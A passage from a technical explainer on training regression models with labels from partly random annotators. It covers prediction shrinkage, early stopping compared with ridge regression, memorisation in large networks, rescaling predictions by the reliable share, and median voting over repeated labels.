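The first term now falls only to (1 − p)²c², however long training continues. At p = 0.7, this limit is 9% of c².

In the two-pattern example, suppose that scatter in the labels adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 to each coefficient, so v = 9. At t = 500, the total expected squared error is 26.9. Shrinkage contributes 9, and the rest is fitted noise, split almost equally between the two patterns. The error is lowest, at 18.1, when training stops at about t = 7.6. Stopping then removes nearly all the noise from the slow pattern, but shrinkage still contributes 9, about half of the error.

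The company needs some labels it can trust to find the best time to stop training, just as it does to detect the shrinkage. Toner and Storkey (2024) study classification in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, but they note that in regression, early stopping is unlikely to correct for a small positive amount added to the targets in both the training and held-out sets.

With random annotators, stopping by the held-out labels can even add to the shrinkage. The held-out labels in the example centre on a coefficient of 7, not 10. Training further therefore seems to gain less than it really does, and the held-out error starts to rise sooner:

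| When training stops | Time t | Expected fast coefficient | Expected squared error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest error on held-out labels from the same annotators | 1.9 | 5.9 | 23.1 |
| Lowest error on trusted held-out labels | 7.6 | 7.0 | 18.1 |
| Long after both | 500 | 7.0 | 26.9 |

These figures also follow from the formula above. Early stopping still beats training to t = 500 when the company uses its ordinary held-out labels, but it achieves less than half of the possible improvement. The difference is this large because the scatter is large relative to the signal. More data would reduce the difference.

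### The connection to ridge regression

Ridge regression also reduces variance. It trains to the end but adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. It fits a share s/(s + λ) of each pattern, while early stopping at time t fits 1 − e^(−ts). Both keep most of the fast patterns and little of the slow ones. Yao and colleagues note that λ corresponds roughly to 1/t.

For t = 5, the matching ridge penalty is λ = 1/t = 0.2. In the two-pattern example, ridge regression with this penalty would fit 83% of the fast pattern and 4.8% of the slow one, compared with 99% and 4.9% for early stopping. The match is inexact but close enough to give similar errors. Ali and colleagues proved that the error of early-stopped gradient flow in estimating the weights is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t. The ratio is at most 1.22 when both methods use their best settings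 and the errors are averaged over many possible true rules. In one of their simulations, with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the two methods' best errors differed by less than half a percent.

*On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) analyses gradient descent with any starting weights and any schedule of step sizes, and gives conditions under which stopping early helps. In the model of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, whenever early stopping improves on interpolation, ridge regression with the best penalty does slightly better still. Early stopping acts like a ridge penalty of a different size for each pattern, and in their model those sizes are never quite the best.

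Ridge regression doesn't remove the shrinkage either. Its predictions are also weighted sums of the labels, so the derivation above applies unchanged. With λ = 0.2, the expected fast coefficient is 8.3 from clean labels and 5.8 from mixed ones, again a ratio of 0.7. Both methods shrink predictions towards zero, in addition to the shrinkage caused by the random annotators.

The constant ratio is useful in practice because the earlier correction for shrinkage works no matter when the company stops training. If the labels are centred, dividing the predictions by p gives, on average, what the clean-trained model would have predicted at the same point in training.

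### Training on fresh labels

A network that gets a fresh label at every step has no fixed random labels to memorise. Montanari and Urbani (2025) note in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* that, under weak assumptions, the gap between training error and error on new items stays negligible as long as training doesn't reuse data.

The simplest case is a single kind of item with a true rating of 9. Let z be the prediction, and move it a fraction η of the way towards each new label. Starting from 5 with p = 0.7, the average prediction after j labels is

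$$E[z_j] = 7.8 - 2.8\,(1-\eta)^j$$

With η = 0.01, this gives a prediction of 6.8 after 100 labels and just under 7.8 after 500. The clean-trained model would predict 7.5 and just under 9. The first model's distance from 5 is again 0.7 times the clean-trained model's throughout training, because this update is also linear in the labels.

Each new label moves z a little, so individual predictions keep fluctuating. With the label variance of 5.90 calculated earlier, z fluctuates around 7.8 with a standard deviation of about 0.17. Steps ten times larger would raise that to about 0.56. To stop the fluctuation, the steps have to shrink as training goes on. Yao and colleagues point out that they must shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite, or the prediction will always depend partly on its starting value. A step of 1/j for the j-th label meets both conditions and makes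 z the plain average of all the labels so far. After 10,000 labels, its standard deviation would be about 0.02, but it would still centre on 7.8.

### Networks that learn their own features

The derivation fails when training changes the features, as it does in most networks people use. The kernel then depends on the labels, so doubling every label no longer doubles every prediction. The shrinkage can therefore change during training.

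A network with only two weights is enough to show this. Let its prediction be their product, ab, with both weights starting at 0.1. Under gradient flow on squared error with a target of c, the product q = ab grows at the rate

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 2q\,(c-q)$$

Compare a target of 10, which clean labels would give on average, with a target of 7, which mixed labels would give at p = 0.7. Leaving out the scatter in the labels, the solution is:

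| Training time t | Target 10 (clean) | Target 7 (mixed) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 5.2 | 1.1 | 0.22 |
| 0.6 | 9.9 | 6.0 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 0.70 |

Each weight grows at a rate that depends on the size of the other, so progress is slow at first and speeds up sooner when the target is larger. In the middle of training, the prediction from mixed labels is much less than 0.7 times the prediction from reliable labels alone, and the ratio reaches 0.7 only at the end. Stopping early would therefore increase the shrinkage in this network. This is a toy example, and in other networks the ratio might be above 0.7 during training instead.

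For larger networks, the evidence is about total error. Montanari and Urbani analysed networks with one hidden layer, trained with squared error on labels that depend on a single hidden direction in the inputs, plus bell-shaped noise. Their approximate theory agreed well with simulated networks. If the output weights start small, the network first finds the direction, and in the simplest case its error on new items falls to the lowest level that the noise allows. Much later, after a time that grows with the number of hidden units, it fits the noise and gets worse on new items. The hidden units also turn away from the direction they had found, a change they call feature unlearning. The output weights grow at the same time, so the predictions don't necessarily fade to zero.

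In their model, the network is most accurate at the end of the early phase, so that is the best time to stop training. This is because their noise centres on the truth. Noise from random annotators centres on the conditional mean instead, so the same early phase would presumably bring the network close to 7.8. It is less clear how the late phase would change the average prediction, because rising error could come from more variance, more bias or both.

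Han, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, found a similar sequence in a classification network trained on labels that were sometimes flipped. They split the weights into a part that responds to the true signal and a part that responds to irrelevant details of individual training items. At the end of the early stage, the first part is larger, and the network predicts the true class even for the mislabelled items. Later, the second part becomes larger for some of the mislabelled items, and the network reproduces their wrong labels. They proved that error on new items then stays above a fixed level, though they designed their test items to reuse irrelevant details from the training set.

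A classifier with two classes can label an item correctly before its output reaches the true value, because only the sign of the output matters. An output that is 30% too small still has the right sign, but a network whose predicted ratings were 30% too close to 5 at the same stage would be wrong about nearly every item. This pattern therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network reaches the truth first and loses it later.

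The direct test would be to train a regression network with random replacement labels and record at every epoch how far its predictions are too high or too low. A limited search found no such experiment. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's network experiments use squared error and continue after the network has memorised the random labels, but they record how often the network picks the wrong class.

This experiment wouldn't be difficult. At each epoch, a researcher could fit a straight line to the predictions for new items against their true ratings, once for the network trained on mixed labels and once for the network trained on clean labels. If the features hardly change during training, the first slope divided by the second should stay near p. If the ratio rose above p early on and fell back later, that would mean the hopeful idea works for networks that learn their own features.

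## What happens once the network has memorised the random labels?

With enough passes over a fixed set of labels, a large network fits the random ones too. The company already has labels for those items, so it mostly cares about predictions on new ones. Experiments from 2026 suggest that memorisation does little harm to these predictions in large, deep networks that choose between two classes, although researchers had long expected it to spoil them. For ratings, memorisation probably adds scatter to the existing shrinkage, and the amount can be large or small depending on the network.

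### The older picture: patterns first, wrong labels later

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared networks trained on real labels with networks trained on random ones. They trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starts and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 images. With real labels, the network got some images right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With random labels, error rates varied much less between images. They suggest that easy images follow simple patterns, which a network learns within the first epoch. Random labels take longer to learn because they follow no pattern.

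*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows this in ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled photographs, but later it predicted their wrong labels instead.

They also proved that a simple linear classifier goes through the same two stages. At the start, every example contributes about equally to the gradient, so the correctly labelled majority sets its direction. As the classifier fits those examples, their contribution shrinks, and the wrongly labelled examples, which it hasn't yet fitted, dominate the gradient. The proof uses coin-flip labels, which is the label model used here with two classes. If the weights start at zero, the coin flips cancel on average in the first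 step, leaving a gradient with the right direction but only p times its strength with clean labels. The lost strength matters little because a classifier mostly needs the direction.

The practical advice was to stop training between the two stages. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019) supported this advice in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, where they proved that gradient descent essentially ignores wrong labels in its first few iterations. Fitting the wrong labels takes many more steps and moves the weights far from their initial values. This result is compatible with the constant shrinkage derived in the previous section if ignoring a wrong label means that the network still chooses the right class.

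Memorisation is harmful in some settings. In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed a small convolutional network (a type designed for images) on items in which irrelevant detail is much stronger than the signal. With ordinary gradient descent, the network memorised the detail and misclassified at least 24% of new items. When they flipped a small, freshly chosen share of the labels at every step, the network learned the signal, because changing labels are hard to memorise.

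Newer work has found the two stages in other networks and with labelling mistakes made by people. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, Bathula and Joshi (2026) measured how many directions the individual examples pull the network in. The number rose while networks memorised wrong labels and fell once they had finished. This happened in convolutional networks, in Vision Transformers (a more recent design), and on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with human annotators' errors.

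We can't tell from the order in which a network learns how much damage the second stage does. Arpit and colleagues already had a hint that the damage might be small. They added noise to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and found that larger networks did best. They guessed that extra weights let a network fit noise without disturbing what it had learned from real examples. With random labels on CIFAR-10, though, they saw no relation between network size and accuracy.

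### Large networks that memorise everything and get no worse

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested the guess. They trained networks on 7,000 photographs from CIFAR-10: 2,800 cats labelled +1, 2,800 dogs labelled −1, and 1,400 automobiles, each with a fixed random label of +1 or −1. During training, they tracked the share of 2,000 new cats and dogs that the network misclassified, and the share of automobiles whose random label it had not yet reproduced.

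In the simplest network, only the last layer was trained, and the earlier layers kept their random starting values. The others were convolutional networks with two, four and six layers and two deeper residual networks, whose extra connections let signals skip layers. Each came in three sizes, with about 1, 10 and 100 weights per training image. Training minimised squared error for 1,500 epochs, without any of the usual measures against overfitting, and results were averaged over about 30 runs for each network.

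The fixed-feature network and the smaller or shallower ones became less accurate on new photographs of cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles, as the older account predicts. But the large, deep networks were most accurate on new photographs after they had memorised every automobile, so stopping their training earlier would not have visibly improved their accuracy.

This experiment counts a label as memorised once the network's output has the same sign as the label. If the random label is +1, an output of 0.1 is enough. For ratings centred on 5, this would be like counting a label of 1.7 as memorised as soon as the prediction dropped below 5. The training loss was still above zero after 1,500 epochs, so the networks had not strictly interpolated the labels.

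The result held when Boncoraglio and Zdeborová repeated the experiment with cross-entropy, randomly cropped and mirrored photographs, and a learning rate that fell over time, a setup closer to how people train image classifiers in practice. All five architectures memorised every random label and then stayed near their best accuracy, most of them for well over 1,000 epochs. Other runs varied the optimiser, the batch size, the number of training images (from 1,536 to 9,216) and the random share (up to 80%). Error settled at quite different levels in these runs, but didn't rise much afterwards.

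### Why the cats and dogs matter more than the automobiles

The automobile experiment is not a good model of random annotators because all the random labels belong to automobiles, while every cat and dog is labelled correctly. The conditional mean for a cat is therefore +1, its true value, and a network that can tell cars from animals need not shrink its predictions for cats. The equivalent would be careless annotators who rated only one kind of product, for which the company never needed predictions.

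In one control, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová put the random labels on photographs of cats and dogs instead, so that 5,600 photographs had true labels and 1,400 had random ones. Nothing in a photograph indicated which kind of label it had. This is the label model used here with p = 0.8, so the conditional mean for a cat falls from 1 to 0.8.

The results were similar but slightly less clean. With squared error, at the two larger sizes, the deeper networks still reached their lowest error on new photographs after memorising all the random labels. They later deteriorated less than the shallow ones, although some architectures still got visibly worse. With cross-entropy, the networks stayed close to their best accuracy throughout. For a company with random annotators, this control is better evidence than the main experiment, but it supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that late training does little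 harm.

### How memorising can be harmless

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also worked out a case in which a network does best by memorising every label. They used the Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues, in which some labels follow a rule and the rest are coin flips. Each item is a random point in d dimensions, and the rule assigns it to a class according to which side of a flat boundary it lies on. Farné and colleagues call the coin flips "facts" because they also want to study things that a language model has to memorise, such as the capital of France. They point out that, in the training data, these facts are the same as label noise.

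The network has fixed features, so a kernel describes it, as in the previous section. The number of items n and the number of dimensions d are both very large, with a fixed ratio between them. In so many dimensions, two random points are almost always nearly perpendicular. The kernel's value for two different items therefore depends on little more than its slope at zero similarity, written μ₁². An item compared with itself has the maximum similarity, and there the kernel is higher than the slope alone would make it. The excess is μ⋆². Apart from a constant that turns out not to matter, the table of kernel values is

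$$K \approx \mu_1^2\, C + \mu_\star^2\, I$$

where C holds the ordinary similarities between items and I is the identity matrix.

The network learns the rule through the C part, which connects different items, so that fitting one label changes the predictions for others. The I part connects each item only to itself. This makes it well suited to storing random labels, because the network can correct its prediction for one training item without changing the others. These stored corrections don't directly affect the prediction for a new item, because the I part doesn't connect it to any training item.

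At the end of training, the network reproduces every training label. For new items, however, it uses only part of each pattern in C. If the pattern's eigenvalue is s, that part is

$$\frac{s}{s+b}, \qquad b = \frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}$$

This is the ridge regression formula from the previous section, with b as the penalty. A network that has memorised all its labels therefore makes the same predictions for new items as a ridge regression that fits none of them exactly.

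A ridge penalty can be too small or too large, and the best value depends on how noisy the labels are. In this model, the rule's linear score explains a share a² = 2p²/π of the variation in the labels, and the best b is the unexplained share divided by the explained share, (1 − a²)/a². Boncoraglio and Zdeborová express the balance as a kernel angle, γ = arctan(μ₁/μ⋆), which is large when the shared part dominates. Its critical value is the arctangent of

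$$c(\varepsilon) = \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}$$

where ε = 1 − p is the random share. The critical angle is about 46° when 10% of the labels are random, 34° at 30% and 24° at 50%. The noisier the labels, the more capacity the kernel needs for storing them separately.

| Kernel | What happens to error on new items |
|---|---|
| Angle above the critical value ("rule-dominated") | Falls, then rises as the network fits the random labels; early stopping helps |
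| Angle below it ("fact-dominated") | Falls until interpolation, but a different kernel would do better |
| Angle exactly at it | Falls until interpolation and reaches the lowest error of any kernel in the family at any time |

Collecting more data doesn't move the boundary between these cases. The network learns the patterns with small eigenvalues last. In a rule-dominated kernel, these patterns add the most noise per unit of signal, so the last part of training does harm, but in a fact-dominated kernel they add the least, so it helps. A larger sample changes which eigenvalues occur and how often, but not whether the noise per unit of signal rises or falls as the eigenvalues shrink. It can therefore change only the size of the gain from stopping. For one kernel mapped in detail, the contours of that gain ran from 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

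Reaching the critical angle takes some luck or tuning. Farné and colleagues' formulas give angles of about 53°, 59° and 73° for three common types of fixed random feature. The critical angle never exceeds 53°, so for all three, early stopping helps at least slightly whenever some labels are random. A Gaussian kernel can reach the critical angle if its width is right. It is still unclear how deep networks get a similar benefit without such tuning. Farné and colleagues also found that networks that learn their own features can memorise random labels while losing less accuracy than fixed kernels, but neither theory explains why.

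### Does this carry over to ratings?

The error in this theory is the share of new items that the network puts in the wrong class:

$$\text{error} = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{q}}\right)$$

Here m measures how strongly predictions line up with the true rule and q is the variance of the predictions. Shrinking every prediction by the same factor shrinks m and √q equally, so their ratio and the error don't change.

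The same m and q also give a squared error. Suppose the labels are ratings, measured from the random annotators' average and scaled so that the true ratings have a variance of 1. Let the random ratings have the same variance. The derivation then works with p in place of p√(2/π), and the squared error against the true ratings is 1 − 2m + q. At p = 0.7, with five training items per dimension and a kernel at its critical angle, the fully trained network does as follows:

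| | Predictions as they are | Predictions divided by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| New items on the wrong side of the average | 14.7% | 14.7% |
| Squared error against the true ratings | 0.27 | 0.20 |

Dividing the predictions by p removes about a quarter of the squared error without moving any item across the average. At the critical angle, 1/p is also exactly the best multiplier. With unlimited data, the share of items on the wrong side of the average would fall to zero, but the squared error of the uncorrected predictions would level off at (1 − p)², or 0.09.

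The part of the result about stopping still holds, and shrinkage strengthens it. Predictions are already too close to the average, and stopping early leaves them even closer. At the critical angle, the squared error against the true ratings therefore also falls until interpolation. The same is true for somewhat rule-dominated kernels, with b as low as p times its critical value. For those kernels, held-out labels from the same annotators would again favour stopping too early.

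All of this applies to fixed features. A deep network trained on the cat and dog photographs, including those with random labels, could classify every new photograph correctly and still give outputs near 0.8 instead of 1. The published error rates don't show whether this happens.

### What a memorising network predicts for a new item

The simplest way to memorise is to copy the label of the most similar training item. A training item is most similar to itself, so this copier reproduces every label it has seen. In the running example, the copier gives a new item with a true rating of 9 a reliable annotator's label 70% of the time and a random annotator's label 30%. Its predictions for such items average 7.8, with a variance of about 5.9, the same as the labels themselves.

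A network that predicts the conditional mean also averages 7.8, but with almost no variance. Its squared error against the truth is 1.44, while the copier's is 1.44 + 5.90 = 7.34. Their average absolute errors are much closer, at 1.2 for the network and about 1.4 for the copier. The network is 1.2 points too low on every such item, while the copier is within a few tenths of a point on most of them and off by several points on many of the rest. A company that wanted to rank reviews would be much better off with the network.

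Collecting more labels doesn't help the copier. The most similar training item gets closer to the new one, but it still has a single label, which is random 30% of the time. Averaging the labels of the five most similar items would cut the variance to 1.18, but the copier would no longer reproduce the training labels exactly. A network can in principle reduce the variance and still match every training label, like the label-storing learner described earlier, by averaging over many similar items almost everywhere and making a narrow spike at each training item to match its label.

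Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, sorted learning methods by what happens to their error on fresh labels as the training set grows without limit. For regression, they used squared error:

- Benign: the error falls to the lowest value any predictor could achieve. For items with a true rating of 9, that is 5.90.
- Tempered: the error settles at a finite value above the lowest. The copier ends up at 11.8, twice the minimum, because the scatter in the copied label adds to the scatter in the fresh one.
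- Catastrophic: the error grows without limit.

The term "benign" overfitting is misleading for a company with random annotators. A network that overfits benignly predicts the conditional mean of the labels, so its predictions are still fully shrunk even though the scatter is gone.

For kernels trained to interpolation, the category depends on how quickly the eigenvalues decay. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−k), with k above 1, Mallinar and colleagues found that the error on fresh labels tends to k times the noise variance. Overfitting is benign if the decay is extremely slow and catastrophic if it is much faster than any such power, as with a Gaussian kernel. The kernel that describes very wide networks of a common type has k = 1 + 1/d on d-dimensional data, so the excess error is the noise variance divided by d. If every item had a label variance of 5.90 and the data had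 ten dimensions, memorisation would add about 0.59 to the squared error. Together with the error from shrinkage, this would give an item with a true rating of 9 a squared error of about 2.0, well below the copier's 7.34. Adding a ridge penalty makes all of these kernels benign.

They also ran a small regression experiment with a real network. The inputs were random points on a sphere and the labels were scattered around 1, so the right prediction was always 1. At every training set size, the network's error on new items came close to the lowest possible value early on. Once the training error fell below the noise level, the network could reduce it further only by fitting noise, and the error on new items began to rise. That error levelled off above the lowest possible value, which makes this network tempered. There was no shrinkage because the labels were centred on the true value.

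Mallinar and colleagues' classification experiments are harder to reconcile with those of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová. They trained a large residual network to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the labels. Its error on new photographs rose with the share of flipped labels and persisted as the training set grew. This result by itself is compatible with Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's, because a network can stay at its best accuracy to the end of training and still be worse than the best possible predictor. But in a similar experiment on photographs of house numbers, Mallinar and colleagues found that early stopping helped considerably. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová tested more architectures and training methods, on at most 9,216 images, while Mallinar and colleagues studied the effect of increasing the amount of data. Early stopping may matter more for some tasks or dataset sizes, but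 neither set of experiments was designed to test this.

### Measuring what the network has stored

Counting reproduced labels is a crude way to measure memorisation, because a network can match a random label by luck. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) uses an information-theoretic measure of how much a prediction reveals about the label an item received, beyond what the item's true class already reveals. The measure runs from 0, when the prediction reveals nothing more, to 1, when it reveals the label completely. In 89 training runs on MNIST, the measure rose on the training set as the network memorised wrong labels. It stayed near zero on new images, which received noisy labels only after training.

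When the noise depends only on the true class, memorising the random labels can't help the network predict the label that a careless annotator will give to a new item, because that label doesn't depend on anything the network has seen. For example, memorising the training item labelled 1.7 doesn't help predict whether the next annotator will click at random.

The measure separates what a network has stored from what it has learned about items in general. It doesn't capture scatter or shrinkage in the predictions for new items, so a value near zero on those items doesn't mean the predictions are good. In the running example, the value would be zero for a network that predicts 9, for one that predicts 7.8, and for the copier.

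### Error can rise and then fall again

Held-out error sometimes falls, rises while the network fits noisy labels, and then falls again. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mention this pattern, called epoch-wise double descent, as one sign that the harm from late training depends on the network's size and on how it is trained. A company that stops training at the first rise can miss a lower error later.

The formula from the previous section can produce the same curve with only two patterns. In this example, p = 0.7 and the noise in each pattern has variance 9. The fast pattern has an eigenvalue of 1 and a true coefficient of 2, so it is mostly noise. The slow pattern has an eigenvalue of 0.001 and a true coefficient of 6. The expected squared error starts at 40.0, dips to 39.3 at t = 0.2, rises to 44.4 by t = 3, and falls to 21.6 by t = 5,000. The error rises before it falls because the network fits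 the noise in the fast pattern long before it learns much of the signal in the slow one.

The shrinkage factor stays at 0.7, so the second fall comes from signal that the network was slow to learn. Of the 21.6 that remains, about 3.6 is due to shrinkage, which further training would not remove.

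## How far does the result fall short of clean training, and does more data help?

Neither more data nor longer training removes the shrinkage. Extra labels reduce the scatter in the predictions, which helps a lot at first. In the example below, though, shrinkage causes most of the error once the company has a few hundred labels, while the error of a model trained on clean labels keeps falling towards zero with more data. A company that knows how its random annotators behave can remove the shrinkage with simple arithmetic, but it then needs about ten mixed labels to match one reliable label.

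### The error that more data removes, and the error it doesn't

Imagine collecting a fresh set of n labels many times and training a network on each set. The predictions for an item x would have some average and some scatter around it. Writing f̂(x) for the prediction, the expected squared distance from the truth is

$$E\big[(\hat f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big] = \big(E[\hat f(x)]-f^*(x)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}\big(\hat f(x)\big)$$

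The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. With random annotators, the bias is the shrinkage, which doesn't depend on n.

As before, p = 0.7 and the random ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 10. If the true ratings are also spread evenly over this scale, their squared distance from 5 averages 8.33, so the squared bias averages 0.3² × 8.33 = 0.75. If the reliable annotators are sloppier this time, with σ² = 1, the formula for the variance of the labels gives an average of 0.7 + 2.5 + 1.75 = 4.95.

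How much of that label variance ends up in the predictions depends on the model. Suppose the true rating is a weighted sum of the features, and a linear model with 50 parameters is fitted by least squares. The errors in n labels can vary in n independent directions, but the model can fit only 50 of them. Its predictions therefore have a total squared error of 50 × 4.95 over the n items, or about 248/n per item.

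With 330 labels, the variance equals the squared bias of 0.75. With fewer labels, variance makes up most of the error, and buying more labels is a good use of money. With 3,300 labels, the variance is only 0.075, and even an unlimited number of further labels would cut the total error by only 9%. The variance and squared bias are equal at 6.6 labels per parameter, which would be 6,600 labels for a model with 1,000 parameters.

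A clean-trained model has no bias here and a variance of 50/n, so it reaches an error of 0.75 with 67 labels. In this example, a model trained on millions of mixed labels without correction does no better than one trained on 67 reliable labels.

That last figure is only approximate, because the formula describes the error on the training items. For new items with normally distributed features, the variance is larger by a factor of n/(n − 51), which matters when n is small. The crossover moves from 330 to about 380 labels, and the competitor needs about 118 reliable labels instead of 67. Label variance also differs between items, from 3.2 for a true rating of 5 to 8.45 at either end of the scale, but with 50 parameters this hardly changes the total.

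The numbers are less certain to hold for a neural network. Networks often have more weights than there are labels, and their variance can fall more slowly than 1/n, or level off above zero as it does for the copier in the previous section. That would delay the crossover or prevent it. The squared bias of 0.75 is more likely to hold, because it applies to any network that ends up centred on the conditional mean.

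### Dividing by p

The earlier correction, which requires knowing p and m, removes the bias from the predictions. But it divides by p, which multiplies the variance by 1/0.49, so the error becomes about 505/n.

| Number of labels | Clean-trained model | Mixed labels, uncorrected | Mixed labels, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.25 | 1.99 | 2.53 |
| 330 | 0.15 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
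| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.77 | 0.05 |
| 100,000 | 0.0005 | 0.75 | 0.005 |

Rescaling slightly increases the error with fewer than about 340 labels and greatly reduces it with more. More data is useful again, because the error now falls towards zero at the same rate as the clean-trained model's.

The rescaled model always has about ten times the error of the clean-trained one (4.95/0.49 = 10.1), so ten mixed labels are worth about one reliable label. Seven of those ten labels are reliable, so a company that could identify them would have seven labels' worth of information instead of one. Rescaling corrects the average effect of the random labels but does not remove the random variation they add to the data.

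The rate depends heavily on p:

| Reliable share p | Squared bias | Labels at which variance equals squared bias | Mixed labels worth one reliable label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 1,490 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 570 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 0.75 | 330 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.08 | 162 | 27 |
| 0.3 | 4.08 | 97 | 88 |

The number of mixed labels needed to match one reliable label also depends on how careful the reliable annotators are. If their errors had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 1, it would take about 140 mixed labels at p = 0.7. The smaller errors would improve the mixed labels only slightly, but would make a label known to be reliable far more informative.

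If the company wrongly believes that p is 0.8, a squared bias of 0.13 remains. If it believes that p is 0.6, the squared bias is 0.23, so guessing too high is a little safer than guessing too low. Any guess between about 0.54 and 1 leaves less bias than doing nothing. Getting m wrong by one point moves every prediction by 0.43, which adds 0.18 to the squared error. Collecting more mixed labels doesn't reduce any of these errors.

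A few expert ratings are enough to estimate the correction, because the straight-line fit has only two unknown numbers. If the expert is as accurate as a reliable annotator and the network has plenty of mixed labels, 50 expert ratings leave an average squared error of about 2/50, or 0.04. Training the 50-parameter model on reliable labels alone would take about 1,250 of them to reach the same error. A company that can afford only a few expert ratings should probably use them to fit the correction, as long as p is roughly the same for every item.

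### Several labels for the same item

A company can also pay several people to rate each item. Whether this reduces the shrinkage depends on how it combines their answers.

Averaging doesn't, because it removes only scatter. Under squared error, there isn't even a difference between training on the average ȳ of an item's k labels and training on the labels separately:

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(z-y_j)^2 = (z-\bar y)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(y_j-\bar y)^2$$

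The last term doesn't involve the prediction z, so the gradient points in the same direction for both versions. With a fixed number of labels, averaging three per item cuts the variance of each target to a third but also leaves a third as many items, so the two effects cancel.

Unlike the mean, the median can stay correct when some labels are outliers. If the reliable annotators are exactly right, the median of three labels is right whenever at least two of them are reliable. At p = 0.7, this happens 78% of the time. With five labels, the median is right at least 84% of the time. For an item with a true rating of 9, the expected target rises from 7.8 for the mean to 8.4 for the median of three and 8.7 for the median of five.

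*Clean or Annotate* (2021), a study of how to spend a labelling budget on classification tasks, compares labelling 12,000 items once with labelling 4,000 items three times. For the same budget of ratings, the 50-parameter model would do roughly as follows, still assuming that reliable annotators make no errors:

| Use of 12,000 labels | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 items, one label each | 0.75 | 0.018 | 0.77 |
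| 4,000 items, mean of three | 0.75 | 0.018 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 items, median of three | 0.16 | 0.018 | 0.18 |
| 2,400 items, median of five | 0.05 | 0.013 | 0.06 |
| 12,000 items, one label each, rescaled by 1/p | 0 | 0.036 | 0.04 |

The median of five labels does nearly as well as rescaling, and the company doesn't need to know p or m to use it. It also works when p varies between items, as long as p stays well above one half. I think this is the best argument for buying repeated labels.

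The argument has three limits. If reliable annotators err by about a point, even the median of unlimited labels has a squared bias of about 0.08, because most random ratings of a good item fall below its true rating. If p is below one half, extra labels make a reliable majority less likely. At p = 0.4, the chance falls from 35% with three labels to 32% with five. Finally, when the budget is small, collecting several labels per item leaves too few items. The simulations in *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) include a budget of 250 judgements spent on 50 observations with five votes each. A model with 50 parameters could fit 50 items exactly, including the errors in their labels.

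### Experiments on new items against repeated labels

Most of the experiments are on classification, where a majority vote takes the place of the median. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) trained networks to recognise the handwritten digits in MNIST, using simulated labellers who were wrong 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the time. They varied the number of votes per image from 1 to 99, and counted how many labels each network needed to reach a given accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

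Their wrong labels are equally likely to be any of the nine other digits, so this is equivalent to the random-annotator model. Lemire Paquin and colleagues convert between the two by noting that a random label is correct by chance one time in ten. If 20% of labels are wrong, about 22% are random, and if 80% are wrong, about 89% are random.

With 20% wrong labels, one vote per image needed about as many labels as three to reach accuracies up to 98%. Beyond that, repeated votes needed far fewer. Three votes per image reached 99% after 5.5 million labels, while single votes took 28 million and never reached 99.2%. The best number of votes rose with the noise, from five per image at 20% and 40% wrong labels to 11 at 60% and 15 at 80%.

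These results probably overstate the benefit of repeated labels. MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so a network that has used millions of labels has long since run out of new images. Bertram and colleagues drew new labels each time an image was repeated, so the comparison is mainly between taking a vote over several labels and training on each label separately. At 80% wrong labels, networks given one or three votes per image did no better than chance. The true digit was still more than twice as common as any other label, so the labels did contain information about the digit, and the networks presumably failed because of how they were trained.

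A more natural example was poker, where the network had to predict which of two hands would win. Each label came from dealing the remaining cards at random, so the better hand sometimes lost. With fewer deals per example, the network improved faster at first but reached a lower peak, while too many deals wasted the budget.

The best number of votes might also vary during training or between items. Starting with single votes and increasing the number later usually beat a fixed number. Bertram and colleagues tried collecting votes on each image until a statistical test showed that the votes weren't spread evenly over the ten digits. With 20% wrong labels, this method used an average of about three votes per image and reached 99.3% accuracy after 15 million labels, against 63 million for the best fixed number. It did worse than a fixed number with 60% and 80% wrong labels, where the number of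 votes needed varied widely. *Learning with Different Amounts of Annotation* (2021) proposes a similarly uneven budget, with many labels for some items, one for others and none for the rest.

Other studies favour labelling new items over relabelling old ones under some conditions. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) concludes that labelling many items once is better when items are cheap and labels expensive, as long as the workers' quality is above a threshold. *Drawing the Same Bounding Box Twice?* (2023), which studied networks that locate objects in images, found that repeated labels were worth their cost only with training methods designed for multiple annotators.

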